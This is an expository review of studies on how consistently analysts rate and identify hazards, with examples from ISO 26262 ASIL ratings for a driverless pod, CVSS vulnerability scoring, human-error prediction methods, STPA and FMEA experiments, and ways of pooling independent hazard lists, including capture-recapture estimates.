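| C1 | 99% or more | B | Recommended | Recommended |

If one analyst thinks 85% of people could jump clear of a vehicle and another thinks 95%, they will assign different classes, and neither can check the percentage before the vehicle exists. The second analyst's company then has less reason to pay for fault injection testing, in which engineers introduce faults on purpose to see how the software responds. Back-to-back testing, in which they compare the finished code with the model it came from, adds considerable cost.

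Analysts also have reasons to prefer one rating over another. Khastgir and colleagues write that the car industry is always driven towards lower ASILs to keep costs down. However, *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that the standard tells analysts to classify conservatively. How analysts define a hazard also affects the rating. *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles* (Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2017) notes that analysts are tempted to rate the worst case of a broadly defined hazard, while a longer list of narrow hazards may give some subsystems a lower ASIL.

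Using fewer levels on a scale would not solve the problem. In the method for machine controls that Malm and colleagues describe from ISO 13849-1, analysts choose between only two severities, slight and irreversible injury. They have less room to disagree, but a disagreement about severity moves the required performance level by two levels on a five-level scale.

### Twelve experts and a driverless pod

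Khastgir and colleagues tested whether specialists assign the same ASIL to the same event. They recruited 12 people with car safety experience from North America and Europe and divided them into three groups of four. Each group rated two events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. The pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist in one event and brakes when it should not in the other. The researchers supplied both events, so the groups could differ only in their ratings.

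The workshop had four rounds of 25 minutes. Each group kept its moderator throughout, while other members changed groups after rounds one and three. Before round three, the researchers handed out rules for rating severity and controllability. They wrote no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4.

| Round | Rules | Pod hits a person: ASIL from three groups | Pod brakes wrongly: ASIL from three groups |
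|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different classes | Three different classes |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two classes apart | A, A, A |

In round two, three groups rated the same event, a pod running into people. One group's rating would have left the manufacturer with no ISO 26262 requirements for that event, while the other two groups' ratings would have put it one class below the strictest.

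The rules replaced judgement with lookup tables. The severity table uses the type of obstacle, the pod's speed and the obstacle's speed. If a pedestrian is walking towards the pod at 5 km/h, the severity is S2 when the pod is travelling at 15 km/h and S3 at 17 km/h. The controllability table uses the pod's braking strength, its speed, the distance to the obstacle and the time left before a collision.

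The researchers expected the ratings to converge in round three, but they did not. All three groups had rated the collision S3 in round two. After receiving the rules, two groups chose S2 and one chose S3. The groups had the same members in both rounds, so a change of members can't explain the split. The event description did not give the pod's speed, and the groups started from different assumptions about the system and the hazard. The researchers had also shortened the rules for the workshop, leaving out details such as the type of collision, and the experts filled these gaps in their own ways. Controllability ratings varied more for both events after the groups received the rules. For the collision, exposure ratings, which had no rules, varied more than severity or controllability ratings.

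All three groups classed wrongful braking as ASIL A in round four, although two rated its severity S1 and the third S2. Since ASIL A requires a total of 7, the first two groups' exposure and controllability ratings must have added up to 6 and the third group's to 5, which cancelled out the difference in severity. Khastgir and colleagues conclude that the rules reduced variation. But by then the participants had also discussed the same two events for more than an hour and swapped groups twice, which might have brought their answers together without any rules. The workshop had no comparison group to separate the two effects.

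Rules can also make analysts consistently wrong. For a pod that is moving at less than 11 km/h, can brake only gently and is more than 6 metres from an obstacle, the table gives C1 if the collision is one to two seconds away, but C2, which means harder to control, if it is more than two seconds away. More time should not make a collision harder to avoid. The researchers had told participants not to question the rules, so every group could have applied this one correctly and agreed on an implausible rating.

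Two of the three groups said the rules made the process more objective. The third said the rules and their parameters were open to interpretation. The groups asked for more context and worked examples, which seems right given how much depended on the unstated speed.

Khastgir and colleagues planned to hold more workshops with revised rules until the ratings fully converged. The trade site Automotive IQ (2017) advertised one in the same four-round format, but no separate results seem to have appeared. In a later framework, Khastgir and colleagues put the severity table into a system that would rate hazards while the vehicle drives, but they did not test agreement again. Sensors in that system could supply the missing speeds, which would remove one source of disagreement but would not correct a bad rule. A thesis, *Testing automated driving systems to calibrate drivers’ trust*, also presents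 the rules as a way to make risk ratings reliable.

Others have tried to improve the rating scale. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that for highly automated vehicles, analysts should derive controllability from separate ratings of transferability and predictability. This would give analysts more definite questions to answer, but it would also add another rating on which they could disagree.

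Agreement can be much better under other conditions. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had two safety engineers review each of 3,000 car hazard cases, all involving unintended drive force. The engineers were first trained on the definitions and on difficult examples, and they agreed on about 90% of the annotations. However, they were checking ratings from earlier workshops, and people who start from the same answer will probably agree more than people who rate from scratch. The 90% also includes written descriptions, not just scores.

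### The same software flaws, scored by 196 people

Computer security offers a larger test. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns answers to eight questions about a software flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores from 9.0 count as critical. Many companies use these scores to decide which flaws to fix first. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each person scored four flaws from short written descriptions, and each flaw had 97 or 99 scorers.

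| Question | Flaw | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over the network or from the local machine? | Harmful image inside a PDF, opened in Google Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local |
| The same | Harmful PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | About 40% network, 60% local |
| Does a user have to do something? | Harmful code stored on a web page | 58% yes |
| Does the damage reach beyond the flawed component's own security scope? | Five different flaws | About 60% no, 40% yes |

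People can understand a flaw in the same way and still answer differently. In the web page question, the code runs when somebody visits the page, and some scorers counted the visit as a user action while others did not. The official examples do count it, but about 30% of the participants had never read the CVSS documentation.

Changing one answer can change a flaw's severity label. With the official answers, the CVSS formula gives the Chrome flaw a score of 8.8, which is high. If the scorer changes only the answer about scope, the score rises to 9.6, which is critical.

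Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of these participants changed at least one severity label. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 had a different label, 24 lower and 27 higher. The changes look more like noise than learning, because the participants had not become generally stricter or more lenient. Some scorers also decide on a score first and then choose answers that produce it. One participant admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score for a flaw that seemed unimportant.

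The survey probably overstates everyday disagreement. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that experts had called problematic, and participants worked alone, whereas an average of ten people take part in a CVSS assessment at work. But published scores often differ too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared scores from the US National Vulnerability Database with those from the organisations that announced the flaws, often the software's makers. The two scores differed for 61% of the about 44,000 flaws that had both.

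Zhang and colleagues then asked the database's staff, six of the organisations and seven other experts why scores differed. Several of the reasons resemble those in hazard analysis. A flaw may allow two attacks, one hard and one easy, and scorers choose different ones. Analysts who lack details may assume the worst case. Some suppliers switch on a protection by default and give a lower score because of it. Zhang and colleagues consider this last difference correct, since the flaw is less dangerous in that supplier's product.

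Agreement on a score does not make it correct. Three of four published assessments of a flaw in runC, a program that isolates applications from the rest of a computer, rated the attack as requiring no privileges. Two analysts who had carried out the attack disagreed, because they had needed full administrator rights inside the isolated application.

Scores have moved closer together recently. Before 2025, 48% of the organisations typically differed from the database on at least one answer, and afterwards 16% did. Flaw descriptions grew longer over the same period, which may have helped. But these percentages count a flaw as agreed when the database has no score of its own for it, so they would also fall if the database included scores for fewer flaws.

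Raters given a fixed scoring guide and practice examples can agree closely on severity. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. Each completed two practice cases and then answered 21 questions per threat, and a formula converted the answers into a severity band. Pairs of raters got the same band 92% of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and the bands are broad enough that different answers can produce the same one.

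### Does the order survive?

People who defend risk scores often argue that a team only needs to rank the hazards correctly, since it will start at the top of the list whatever the scores are. If one team's RPNs are all double another's, the two teams have the same priorities. The ammonia exercise gave this argument some support, because the teams agreed on the most likely accident despite very different frequency estimates.

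A team that adds a fixed number of points to every severity score, rather than doubling it, can change the order of the RPNs. Suppose one failure is scored 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detection, giving an RPN of 192, and another is scored 8, 3 and 9, giving 216. If a second team scores severity one point higher for both and agrees on everything else, the RPNs become 256 and 243, and the first failure now ranks above the second.

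In round two, the pod experts disagreed on the order of two events. Two groups gave the collision a higher ASIL than the wrongful braking, while the third reversed the order, rating the collision QM and the braking A. The radiotherapy centres in Detroit and Boston had agreed little more closely when they ranked a shared list of 87 failures.

Analysts who rank hazards in the same order can still arrive at different requirements when those requirements depend on fixed levels. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) reports that the same 113 software flaws average 6.37 under version 2 of CVSS and 7.55 under version 3. A company that fixes every flaw scored 7.0 or higher would probably have more to fix under version 3, even if both versions ranked the flaws identically. Similarly, if one car maker rates every event one class lower than another does, their priorities will be in the same order,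 but the first will have weaker test requirements for every event with an ASIL.

The choice of scoring system can alter priorities more than the choice of analyst. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorted flaws into categories using CVSS and three other systems, and found that CVSS agreed with each of them no better than chance. The systems measure different things, such as how much damage a flaw could do and how likely attackers are to use it, so their low agreement is not evidence that analysts disagree. But a company that switches systems may well fix different flaws first, even though its analysts' judgments of those flaws haven't changed.

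## How expertise, team make-up and method structure affect agreement

An organisation that wants its hazard analyses to depend less on who does them can train its analysts, choose its teams more carefully or adopt a stricter method. The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Researchers have tested the effect of expertise in experiments, though mostly with simple machines. Much of the advice about teams is based on the experience of team leaders. Those who propose stricter methods often argue that the methods improve consistency, but don't test this by having several analysts apply them separately.

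### Knowing the system and knowing the method

An analyst may know the system well but the method poorly, or the reverse. The delivery robot's operator knows which street corners make the video freeze, but may never have heard of an unsafe control action. A consultant who has led dozens of STPAs may never have seen the robot.

Some useful experiments on this concern a narrower task, predicting the mistakes people make with a machine, where researchers can check the predictions against mistakes they observe. Stanton and Baber, in *Validating TAFEI*, asked 72 students what could go wrong when somebody buys a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. All the students had used the machine and attended a two-hour session on human error. Half then had an hour's training in TAFEI (task analysis for error identification), in which analysts chart the states a machine can be in and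 mark every move between states that a user could make but shouldn't. The researchers compared the predictions with the mistakes they had seen in 75 real purchases.

The students who used TAFEI predicted an average of 4.3 of 11 kinds of mistake, or 39%, and the others predicted 2.8, or 25%. Stanton and Baber elsewhere give the total as nine, as does their companion paper *Error by design*, which would make the shares 48% and 31%. Either way, learning a method helped people who already knew the machine. But the researchers also gave the TAFEI group a finished task breakdown and diagram of the machine's states, so some of the gain may come from these materials rather than the training.

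*Error by design* concludes that analysts are unlikely to do well if they know only the method or only the machine. The experiment supports only half of this conclusion, because it had no group that knew the method but not the machine. Many consultants are in that position when they start a job.

The TAFEI group repeated the exercise twice, a week apart, and its hit rate rose to 49%. But the students had access to the list of observed mistakes between sessions, so they still missed about half of the mistakes they could already have read about. The correlation between students' accuracy scores in successive sessions also rose, from 0.46 to 0.67. This shows that the same students tended to score well each time, but it doesn't measure whether they found the same mistakes. A student who found five mistakes in one session and five different ones in the next could get the same score both times.

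Stanton and Baber contrast the novices' 49% with expert performance of 90%, from an earlier study of ticket machines on the London Underground. This probably overstates the gap. The earlier study had two analysts and a different machine, and *Error by design* reports that its TAFEI analysis found ten of 15 kinds of mistake, or 67%, with no false alarms. Stanton and Baber also report that by their third session the students had reached the experts' level on an index that averages the hit rate with the share of non-mistakes correctly left out. This is more plausible if the experts found 67% of the mistakes than if they found 90%.

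None of these experiments compared one analyst's list with another's, but hit rates limit how much two analysts can differ on the real hazards. If each finds 90% of them, their lists must share at least 80%. If each finds 67%, the minimum overlap is about a third, and at 39% there may be no overlap. Expertise therefore guarantees agreement on real hazards only when it helps analysts find nearly all of them. This may be possible for a vending machine. Stanton and Baber doubt that novices could succeed at all with complex systems, and they leave it to later studies to show how well their results scale up.

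Such tests remain rare. More than 15 years after calling for changes in how books on ergonomics methods report reliability and validity, Stanton found that very little had changed. In *Making ergonomics accountable*, Baber and Young (2021) say much remains to be done.

### Teams and their leaders

In principle, larger teams should agree better. Suppose each member independently has a 0.39 probability of finding any given hazard, the same rate as the TAFEI students.

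| People who contribute | Share of hazards the team finds | Expected overlap between two such teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 24% |
| 2 | 63% | 46% |
| 5 | 92% | 84% |

Real teams do far worse. The two hospital teams that analysed antibiotic use had 14 members in total, and their lists overlapped by 20%. One reason is that people in a meeting don't search independently. They follow up on what someone else has raised, and they stop when time runs out. Some hazards are also much harder to find than others, and adding another doctor won't help to find one that only a laboratory technician would think of.

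A mix of disciplines should help with that, but it doesn't necessarily make teams agree more with each other. In the Detroit and Boston study, the physicists agreed across sites somewhat more than the full groups did, and Detroit's physicists and therapists disagreed sharply about one failure. Two teams made up only of physicists might therefore agree quite well, partly because neither includes a therapist who might disagree.

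Discussion brought the Ontario physicists' scores closer together, but that shows only that members of one group converge. A company usually needs to know whether a second group would reach the same answer. Discussion could even make two groups differ more, if each adopts the view of its most persuasive member.

Most of what has been written about leaders, dominance and fatigue is practical advice. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, draws on experience of HAZOPs in New Zealand and makes these points, among others:

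- **The leader** should be independent of the project, because a designer will defend the design and a project manager will defend the budget.
- **A dominant member**, especially the leader's boss, can make others withdraw. The leader can put questions to named people, or give the dominant person the job of taking notes.
- **Fatigue** limits lateral thinking. The team should start at 8 am and finish at 3 pm, with a first break after an hour and a half and hourly breaks from then on.
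- **Time** is often too short, because somebody fixed the number of days before the leader had seen the drawings.
- **Experts on call** can answer questions that others raise, but cannot raise any themselves.

Each of these could lower agreement. If one person does all the talking, a team of five works like a team of one, and the expected overlap in the table above falls from 84% to 24%. A tired team will probably examine the last part of the plant less carefully than the first, so two teams that work through the drawings in opposite orders could miss different things. But Feltoe gives no measurements, and the advice is about the quality of a single study. Researchers could test whether breaks affect agreement by giving some teams hourly breaks and others none, then comparing how much the lists overlap within each group.

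Fatigue can also distort comparisons between methods. For *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues held three one-day workshops on different kinds of automated mining, each with eight or nine people from the industry. Every group used four methods in the same order: a preliminary hazard analysis, a form of FMEA, a method called SAfER that examines the strategies people use in their work, and STPA. The STPA session ran from 2:15 to 3:30 pm, ending half an hour after Feltoe would stop. By then the participants were probably tired, but they had also spent most of the day thinking about the same machines. Any difference between the STPA results and the earlier ones could come from the method, the fatigue or the practice.

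### Separating the analyst from the method

To measure the effect of a method, researchers need several teams per method, all analysing the same system. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards for the delivery robot with HAZOP, and another lists 60 with STPA. The difference could be due to the method or the team. If a second HAZOP team then lists 70 and a second STPA team lists 50, both methods average 55, and the original difference seems to come entirely from the teams.

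The same design can also measure overlap. If teams using the same method share no more hazards than teams using different methods, the method has little influence on which hazards people find. This comparison needs at least two teams per method, which gives only one same-method pair for each method. Four teams per method would give six.

*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports on a study that used this design in human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to fail at a given task. An earlier international study had assigned only one team to nearly every method, so researchers could not separate the effects of the analysts from those of the methods. The US study assigned two teams to each of four methods and had a ninth team use a hybrid. All the teams received the same nuclear plant accident scenarios and the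 same definitions of failure. They could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the training staff. The researchers compared the teams' predictions with the performance of four licensed crews in the plant's simulator. All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two.

For most tasks, two teams using the same method gave estimates within a factor of ten of each other. One team might put the chance of failure at 2% and the other at 20%. Most teams also ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, apart from some confusion over the two hardest.

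The teams agreed more than Liao and colleagues expected, but there are reasons for caution. A probability can't exceed 1, so estimates for a very hard task have little room to spread. On the easiest task, where estimates had more room, the teams differed considerably. Some of the analysts had also taken part in the international study and may have learned from it. The simulator results could not show whose estimates were right for the easy tasks, because even if one crew in four would normally fail, four crews would all succeed 32% of the time.

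A major reason analysts using the same method got different results was that they made different decisions about how to apply it. They had to decide which steps of a procedure to count when estimating how long a response takes, and in some methods a small change in the time available greatly changes the probability. Some analysts assumed operators would notice and correct their own errors, while others left this out to be conservative. One team's estimate was far off because the team misunderstood the definition of the failure.

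The teams also used system knowledge differently. Some took the plant staff's opinions more or less directly, while others used them to supplement their own analysis. Liao and colleagues found that relying too heavily on these opinions sometimes made the predictions worse. They also suggest that plant staff may disagree more as scenarios become more complex. If so, consulting plant staff adds another source of variation in the cases where analysts most need help. Interviews seemed to work better when analysts prepared thoroughly and had the staff talk through the whole scenario.

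Two teams using ATHEANA produced more consistent numbers than two teams using SPAR-H, although SPAR-H is more structured. SPAR-H analysts rate a set list of factors, such as the time available, while ATHEANA is more open-ended and relies on a detailed account of how events might unfold. The difference may arise because SPAR-H gives little guidance for the work that comes before the ratings. It may also be due to one weak analysis, since the second SPAR-H team apparently did not check properly whether its probabilities fitted its own findings. Two teams per method are too few to tell.

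The study is the best example here of the right design, but its organisers supplied the failures to assess, so the teams did not have to find any hazards. This probably raised agreement, as in the Uber study.

### Twenty-one students and nine merged lists

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) came close to collecting such data for hazard analysis itself. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups of seven and had each group derive software safety requirements with three techniques: FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Groups A to C worked on three systems as follows.

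| System | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train door control | C | B | A |
| Anti-lock brakes | B | A | C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | A | C | B |

All three groups used each technique, but no two groups used the same technique on the same system. Differences between STPA results could therefore come from the group or from the system.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements each group found by the total that all three techniques produced. The average share was 23% for fault trees, 33% for FMEA and 44% for STPA, with standard deviations of 6, 3 and 4 percentage points. The three unrounded averages add up to exactly 100%, which can happen only if the lists for each system had nothing in common or if a requirement that appeared on two lists counted twice in the total. The second explanation is much more likely, and in that case the shares show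 only how long each list was compared with the other two, not how much the lists overlapped. The small standard deviations are then not evidence that different groups find similar requirements with the same technique.

In each session of the experiment, seven students analysed one system with one technique, then compared their individual requirements and merged them into a common list. The published results cover only the merged lists, but the individual lists would have allowed a direct test of agreement between analysts. Seven lists make 21 pairs, so the nine sessions could have yielded 189 comparisons between people using the same technique on the same system. These comparisons would not have been fully independent, since the students worked as a group, but they would still have been substantial evidence on individual analysts.

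In the questionnaires, the researchers asked the students whether they had never been confused while using STPA, and the answers covered the whole scale from 1 to 5. The students evidently had quite different experiences of the technique, despite having the same training and instructions.

### How structure narrows the choices

A method can reduce the analyst's freedom in several ways, and each leaves some decisions open.

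| Aid | What it fixes | What the analyst still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Guide words | The questions to ask about each element | What the elements are, and which answers are believable |
| Template | The parts that every entry must have | The content of each part |
| Taxonomy | The classes available | Which class applies |
| Reference model | The components and links to look for | How the real system fits the model |
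| Formal rules | The combinations to examine | The variables, and what counts as hazardous |

Templates may raise measured agreement without changing what analysts think. If both teams must name the controller, the action, the type and the context, a researcher can match their entries far more easily than if one team writes "braking problem".

In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) has analysts draw standard software diagrams of how people will use a robot, then use tables that specify which guide words apply to each part of a diagram. The diagrams for one task, in which a robot helps a frail patient to stand up, list nine conditions, such as "the robot is in front of the patient". Applying six guide words to each condition gives 54 possible deviations. Any two analysts who start from the same diagrams will consider the same 54, though Guiochet acknowledges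 that they may interpret a guide word differently.

The results from three robot projects suggest how much room this leaves for analysts to differ. The table below covers the messages that people and robots exchange, including physical contact.

| Project | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst could interpret | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS | 1,397 | 589 | 42% |
| MIRAS | 676 | 163 | 24% |
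| SAPHARI | 2,196 | 87 | 4% |

Guiochet describes the three projects as nearly equal in complexity, but the share of deviations judged meaningful was ten times higher for the PHRIENDS analyst than for the SAPHARI analyst. Each project had its own robot and its own analyst, so we can't tell whether the gap came from differences between the robots or from the analysts' different standards for a meaningful deviation.

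Several deviations can lead to the same hazard, which makes the final list more robust than one would expect from these shares. In the MIRAS project, 98 separate deviations led the analyst to the hazard that the robot makes the patient fall. A second analyst could dismiss half of them and still list it. Only one deviation led to the hazard that the robot gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency, so an analyst who dismissed that deviation would miss the hazard. Two analysts would therefore probably agree on hazards that many deviations lead to and differ on those that depend on a single one.

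Formal rules can also specify the contexts of unsafe control actions. Analysts choose the variables that matter to a controller, list their possible values, and examine every combination. For the robot's brakes, the variables might be whether a person is in the path, whether the pavement is icy, and whether a cyclist is close behind. Three yes/no variables give eight contexts, and checking each context for the four ways an action can be unsafe gives 32 cases. A rule such as "not braking is unsafe whenever a person is in the path" lets analysts classify not braking as unsafe in four of the eight contexts without judging each one separately.

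Two teams with the same variables and rules will produce identical lists, which a computer could generate. Any disagreement therefore comes from the choice of variables and rules. A team that leaves out the cyclist has 16 cases instead of 32, and none of them covers a cyclist running into the back of the robot when it brakes.

A reference control structure helps with an earlier step, drawing the diagram. Diemert and Weber provide one for systems that change their own settings while running, as the delivery robot would if it had a program that lowered its top speed in the rain. The reference diagram separates the driving system from the system that adapts it. The adapting system has four parts, which monitor conditions, analyse them, plan a change and carry it out, all using a shared store of knowledge. Analysts build their own diagram in seven steps, so they are less likely to leave out,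 say, the part that monitors the weather.

The analysts then classify the adaptation, which determines the list of causes they must consider. The adaptation is Type I if every speed setting is safe in any weather. It is Type II if some settings are safe only when the pavement is dry, and the analysts must then also consider whether a weather report could arrive late. The structure removes many small choices but makes this early one more important, because two teams that disagree about the type will work from different lists.

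Diemert and Weber argue for repeatability from their own experience with three systems, but they did not test it. They found that the steps organised their thinking and often led them back to the source documents to check details. There were so many possible loss scenarios that they recorded only one or two for each unsafe control action, and other analysts could easily have picked different ones.

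The direct evidence on method structure is mixed. Analysts of the Uber crash agreed moderately well when given a finished control structure and a list of failure types, but the driverless-pod experts did not converge in their ratings when they first received scoring rules.

### Missing the same hazard together

Stricter methods can also raise agreement for a bad reason, by directing everyone's attention to the same places and away from the rest. Suppose a system has 20 real hazards. With an open method, two teams find ten each and share five. With a strict method whose prompts cover only 12 of the hazards, the teams find 11 each and share ten.

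| | Open method | Strict method |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each team | 10 | 11 |
| Shared | 5 | 10 |
| Jaccard index | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Missed by both | 5 | 8 |

Each team does slightly better with the strict method, and the teams agree far more. But both teams miss eight of the same hazards instead of five, and comparing their lists would reveal very little of the problem.

Guiochet acknowledges two such gaps. The tables leave out "machine" hazards such as electrocution, which other standards cover. The diagrams also have no explicit place for environmental conditions, although a deviation that is harmless in good light may be dangerous in the dark. Analysts could apply the method faithfully and agree completely, yet all miss a lighting hazard because no prompt leads them to consider it. Guiochet recommends using other techniques alongside the method.

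Structure can also produce agreement on hazards that hardly matter. In SHERPA, another method for predicting human error, analysts sort each step of a task into one of five types and then consider up to ten kinds of error for it. In an earlier study that Stanton and Baber cite, novices using SHERPA predicted an average of 15.4 errors that the researchers never observed, compared with 1.5 for novices using TAFEI. Stanton and Baber think novices would rather predict too many errors than miss one. If every analyst listed every possible error, their lists would match perfectly but be useless to the designer. Some of the unobserved errors may still be real, though, because a mistake that one buyer in 100 makes has a 47% chance of not appearing in 75 purchases.

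In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber argue that SHERPA and TAFEI work because they are only semi-structured, so the analyst has less to remember but can still use judgement. This is plausible, but their experiment compared these methods with an unstructured approach and did not include a stricter one.

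## Combining independent analyses of the same system

An organisation that can't get analysts to agree can pay for several separate analyses and combine the resulting lists of hazards. Some disagreement is then useful, since a second list identical to the first would add no new hazards. The benefit depends on how the organisation combines the lists, because a rule that removes mistaken entries will usually remove some real hazards too.

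### Take everything, keep the overlap, or meet

Suppose two teams have analysed the delivery robot, and only one has listed "robot stops on tram tracks". If the company keeps every entry on either list, it keeps this hazard, along with anything either team got wrong. If it keeps only the entries on both lists, it drops the hazard. If it calls a meeting to reconcile the lists, the outcome depends on whether the team that listed the hazard can persuade the other.

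To compare the first two rules, suppose that the robot has 100 real hazards and that each team has a 34% chance of finding each one, independently of the other teams. Suppose also that each team lists ten spurious hazards, which could not lead to harm, and that no two teams list the same one.

| Rule | Real hazards kept | Spurious hazards kept |
|---|---|---|
| One team's list | 34 | 10 |
| Two teams, everything | 56 | 20 |
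| Two teams, only what both found | 12 | 0 |
| Five teams, everything | 87 | 50 |
| Five teams, what at least two found | 55 | 0 |
| Five teams, what at least three found | 22 | 0 |

Keeping only the hazards that at least two of the five teams found works fairly well here. It does better than a single team and removes every spurious entry. A majority vote, however, keeps fewer real hazards than one team finds alone. Voting makes sense when every voter has considered the question, but a team that didn't list the tram tracks has probably never thought about them, so the omission shouldn't count as a vote against including them. In the antibiotic study, keeping only the 17 shared failures would have discarded the other 66.

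Meetings are better at removing entries than at finding new ones. Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl, who developed software tools for meetings at which programmers review each other's work, write that such meetings eliminate false positives but may lose real defects that people found earlier. In controlled experiments on software review, groups that met did not find significantly more defects than people working separately, but they did remove more false positives.

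It therefore makes sense for teams to finish their lists before they meet, keep the originals, and write down why they reject an entry. If the reason is "The robot will not operate in cities with trams", somebody can check it when the company expands to another city. Teams should not treat a hazard as spurious just because only one of them listed it.

### What happened when researchers pooled analyses

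In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode tested pooling with Net-HARMS, which covers both task risks and emergent risks. They compared two groups of participants with an expert analysis written by Dallat and Salmon and reviewed by subject matter experts. Individuals in both groups did poorly, but pooling their analyses improved validity significantly, and the researchers conclude that the method achieves high validity when used this way. In *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, Salmon, King and colleagues (2023) trained 67 healthcare practitioners to use Net-HARMS on the task of giving patients their medication. Their individual results also had poor validity, for both task risks and emergent risks.

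A pooled list contains every correct entry that any participant made, so its hit rate is necessarily at least as high as the best individual's. Whether it is better overall depends on the false alarms, which in this study were risks that participants listed but the expert analysis did not include. Dallat and colleagues had subject matter experts examine these and found that they may be credible risks. If so, the expert analysis was incomplete, and the participants did better than their scores suggest.

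However, "credible" is a fairly weak standard, because most people who read a plausible risk on a list will find it hard to rule out. A stricter test would mix the participants' false alarms with risks the researchers had made up, and check whether reviewers accepted the participants' entries more often.

*Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, by Harris, Stanton and colleagues, gives more detailed numbers. Eight graduate engineers with no expertise in aviation or human factors used SHERPA, the method for predicting human error, to analyse an automatic landing in a modern airliner. Separately, 46 pilots reported 57 kinds of error that they had made or knew a colleague had made. Of these, 52 (91%) had been predicted by at least one engineer.

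The researchers also calculated a validity score, which averages the hit rate with the share of non-errors that an analyst did not predict. An analyst who predicted every possible error would score 0.5. Harris and colleagues put the engineers' individual validity at about 0.6, although the averages in their table are 0.68 for the first session and 0.71 for the second. The pooled score was about 0.9.

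The pooled score looks better than it should because it counts only four false alarms, while each engineer working alone had between 27 and 116. Pooling can't remove false alarms, so the two sets of figures must count different things. The pooled figures cover 240 possible errors, while most of the individual ones cover 373. The experiment is therefore good evidence that several analysts together find more errors than one analyst does, but it can't show how many false alarms they add.

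The researchers had also based much of the pilots' questionnaire on the same breakdown of the landing that they gave the engineers. Pilots could add errors of their own, but an error that the breakdown didn't suggest was less likely to appear in either set of data. Using the same breakdown for both probably raised the pooled hit rate.

### Does pooling just add noise?

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* argues against pooling analyses. It accepts that pooling may find more true causes, but argues that if the analyses are unreliable, false alarms will increase equally: "aggregating noise produces more of it". It holds that safety measures should target recurring patterns. The paper does not test this argument.

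The calculation with 100 hazards partly supports the objection. The first team contributes 34 real hazards and ten spurious ones. The fifth contributes only about six real hazards that no earlier team found, but also adds ten spurious ones. As a company adds teams, a growing share of the new hazards they report is spurious.

However, a spurious hazard does much less harm than a missed one. Suppose the fifth team's analysis takes 96 person-hours, the estimate for an average healthcare FMEA, and an engineer spends two hours on each of its 16 new entries. The company spends 128 hours to find six real hazards, or about 21 hours each. That is a good use of time if one of the six is the detector's failure to recognise wheelchair users, but a poor one if all six involve only scratched paint.

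Harris and colleagues likewise write that more false alarms are perfectly acceptable in a safety-critical industry if the hit rate rises with them. Between the first and second sessions, one of their engineers went from 62 to 98 hits out of 104, while his or her false alarms rose from 76 to 116.

Spurious hazards take time to review, and if reviewers fail to dismiss one, the company may add an unnecessary safeguard that can itself cause harm. For example, a robot that brakes for anything that might be a person will sometimes stop in the middle of a road crossing. An engineer with 137 entries to read may also skim the last 50. Pooling therefore works only if somebody has the time and knowledge to review the pooled list.

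The objection seems stronger for accidents than for hazards. A crash has specific causes, and an analyst who names the wrong ones may cause money to be spent on the wrong repair. Hazard analysts try to list everything that could happen, and much of that will never occur.

Low agreement also doesn't tell us how much noise the analyses contain. Two analysts may share few entries because each found different real hazards, or because both were guessing. To find out which, someone has to examine the entries that only one analyst made, as Dallat and colleagues did with their false alarms.

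### Estimating how many hazards nobody listed

Analysts can also use two separate lists to estimate roughly how many hazards are missing from both, with a technique called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count animals, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. They catch, tag and release some animals, then later catch a second sample. The share of the second sample that has tags indicates roughly how much of the population the first sample included, so if few animals have tags, there are probably many more that nobody has caught.

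With hazards, the first team's list is the first catch, and an entry that the second team also lists is a recapture. In the antibiotic study, the second team listed 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If those 50 are typical of all the failures that exist, the second team found 34% of all the failures too. Its list has 50 entries, so the total is 50/0.34, or about 147. The general formula is:

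- estimated total = (length of list A × length of list B) / number shared = 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

The two teams found 83 distinct failures between them, which leaves about 64 that neither listed.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. With this version, the estimated total is about 144. Even if every assumption held, chance alone would give a 95% range of roughly 100 to 185, so the number of failures that both teams missed could be from about 20 to about 100.

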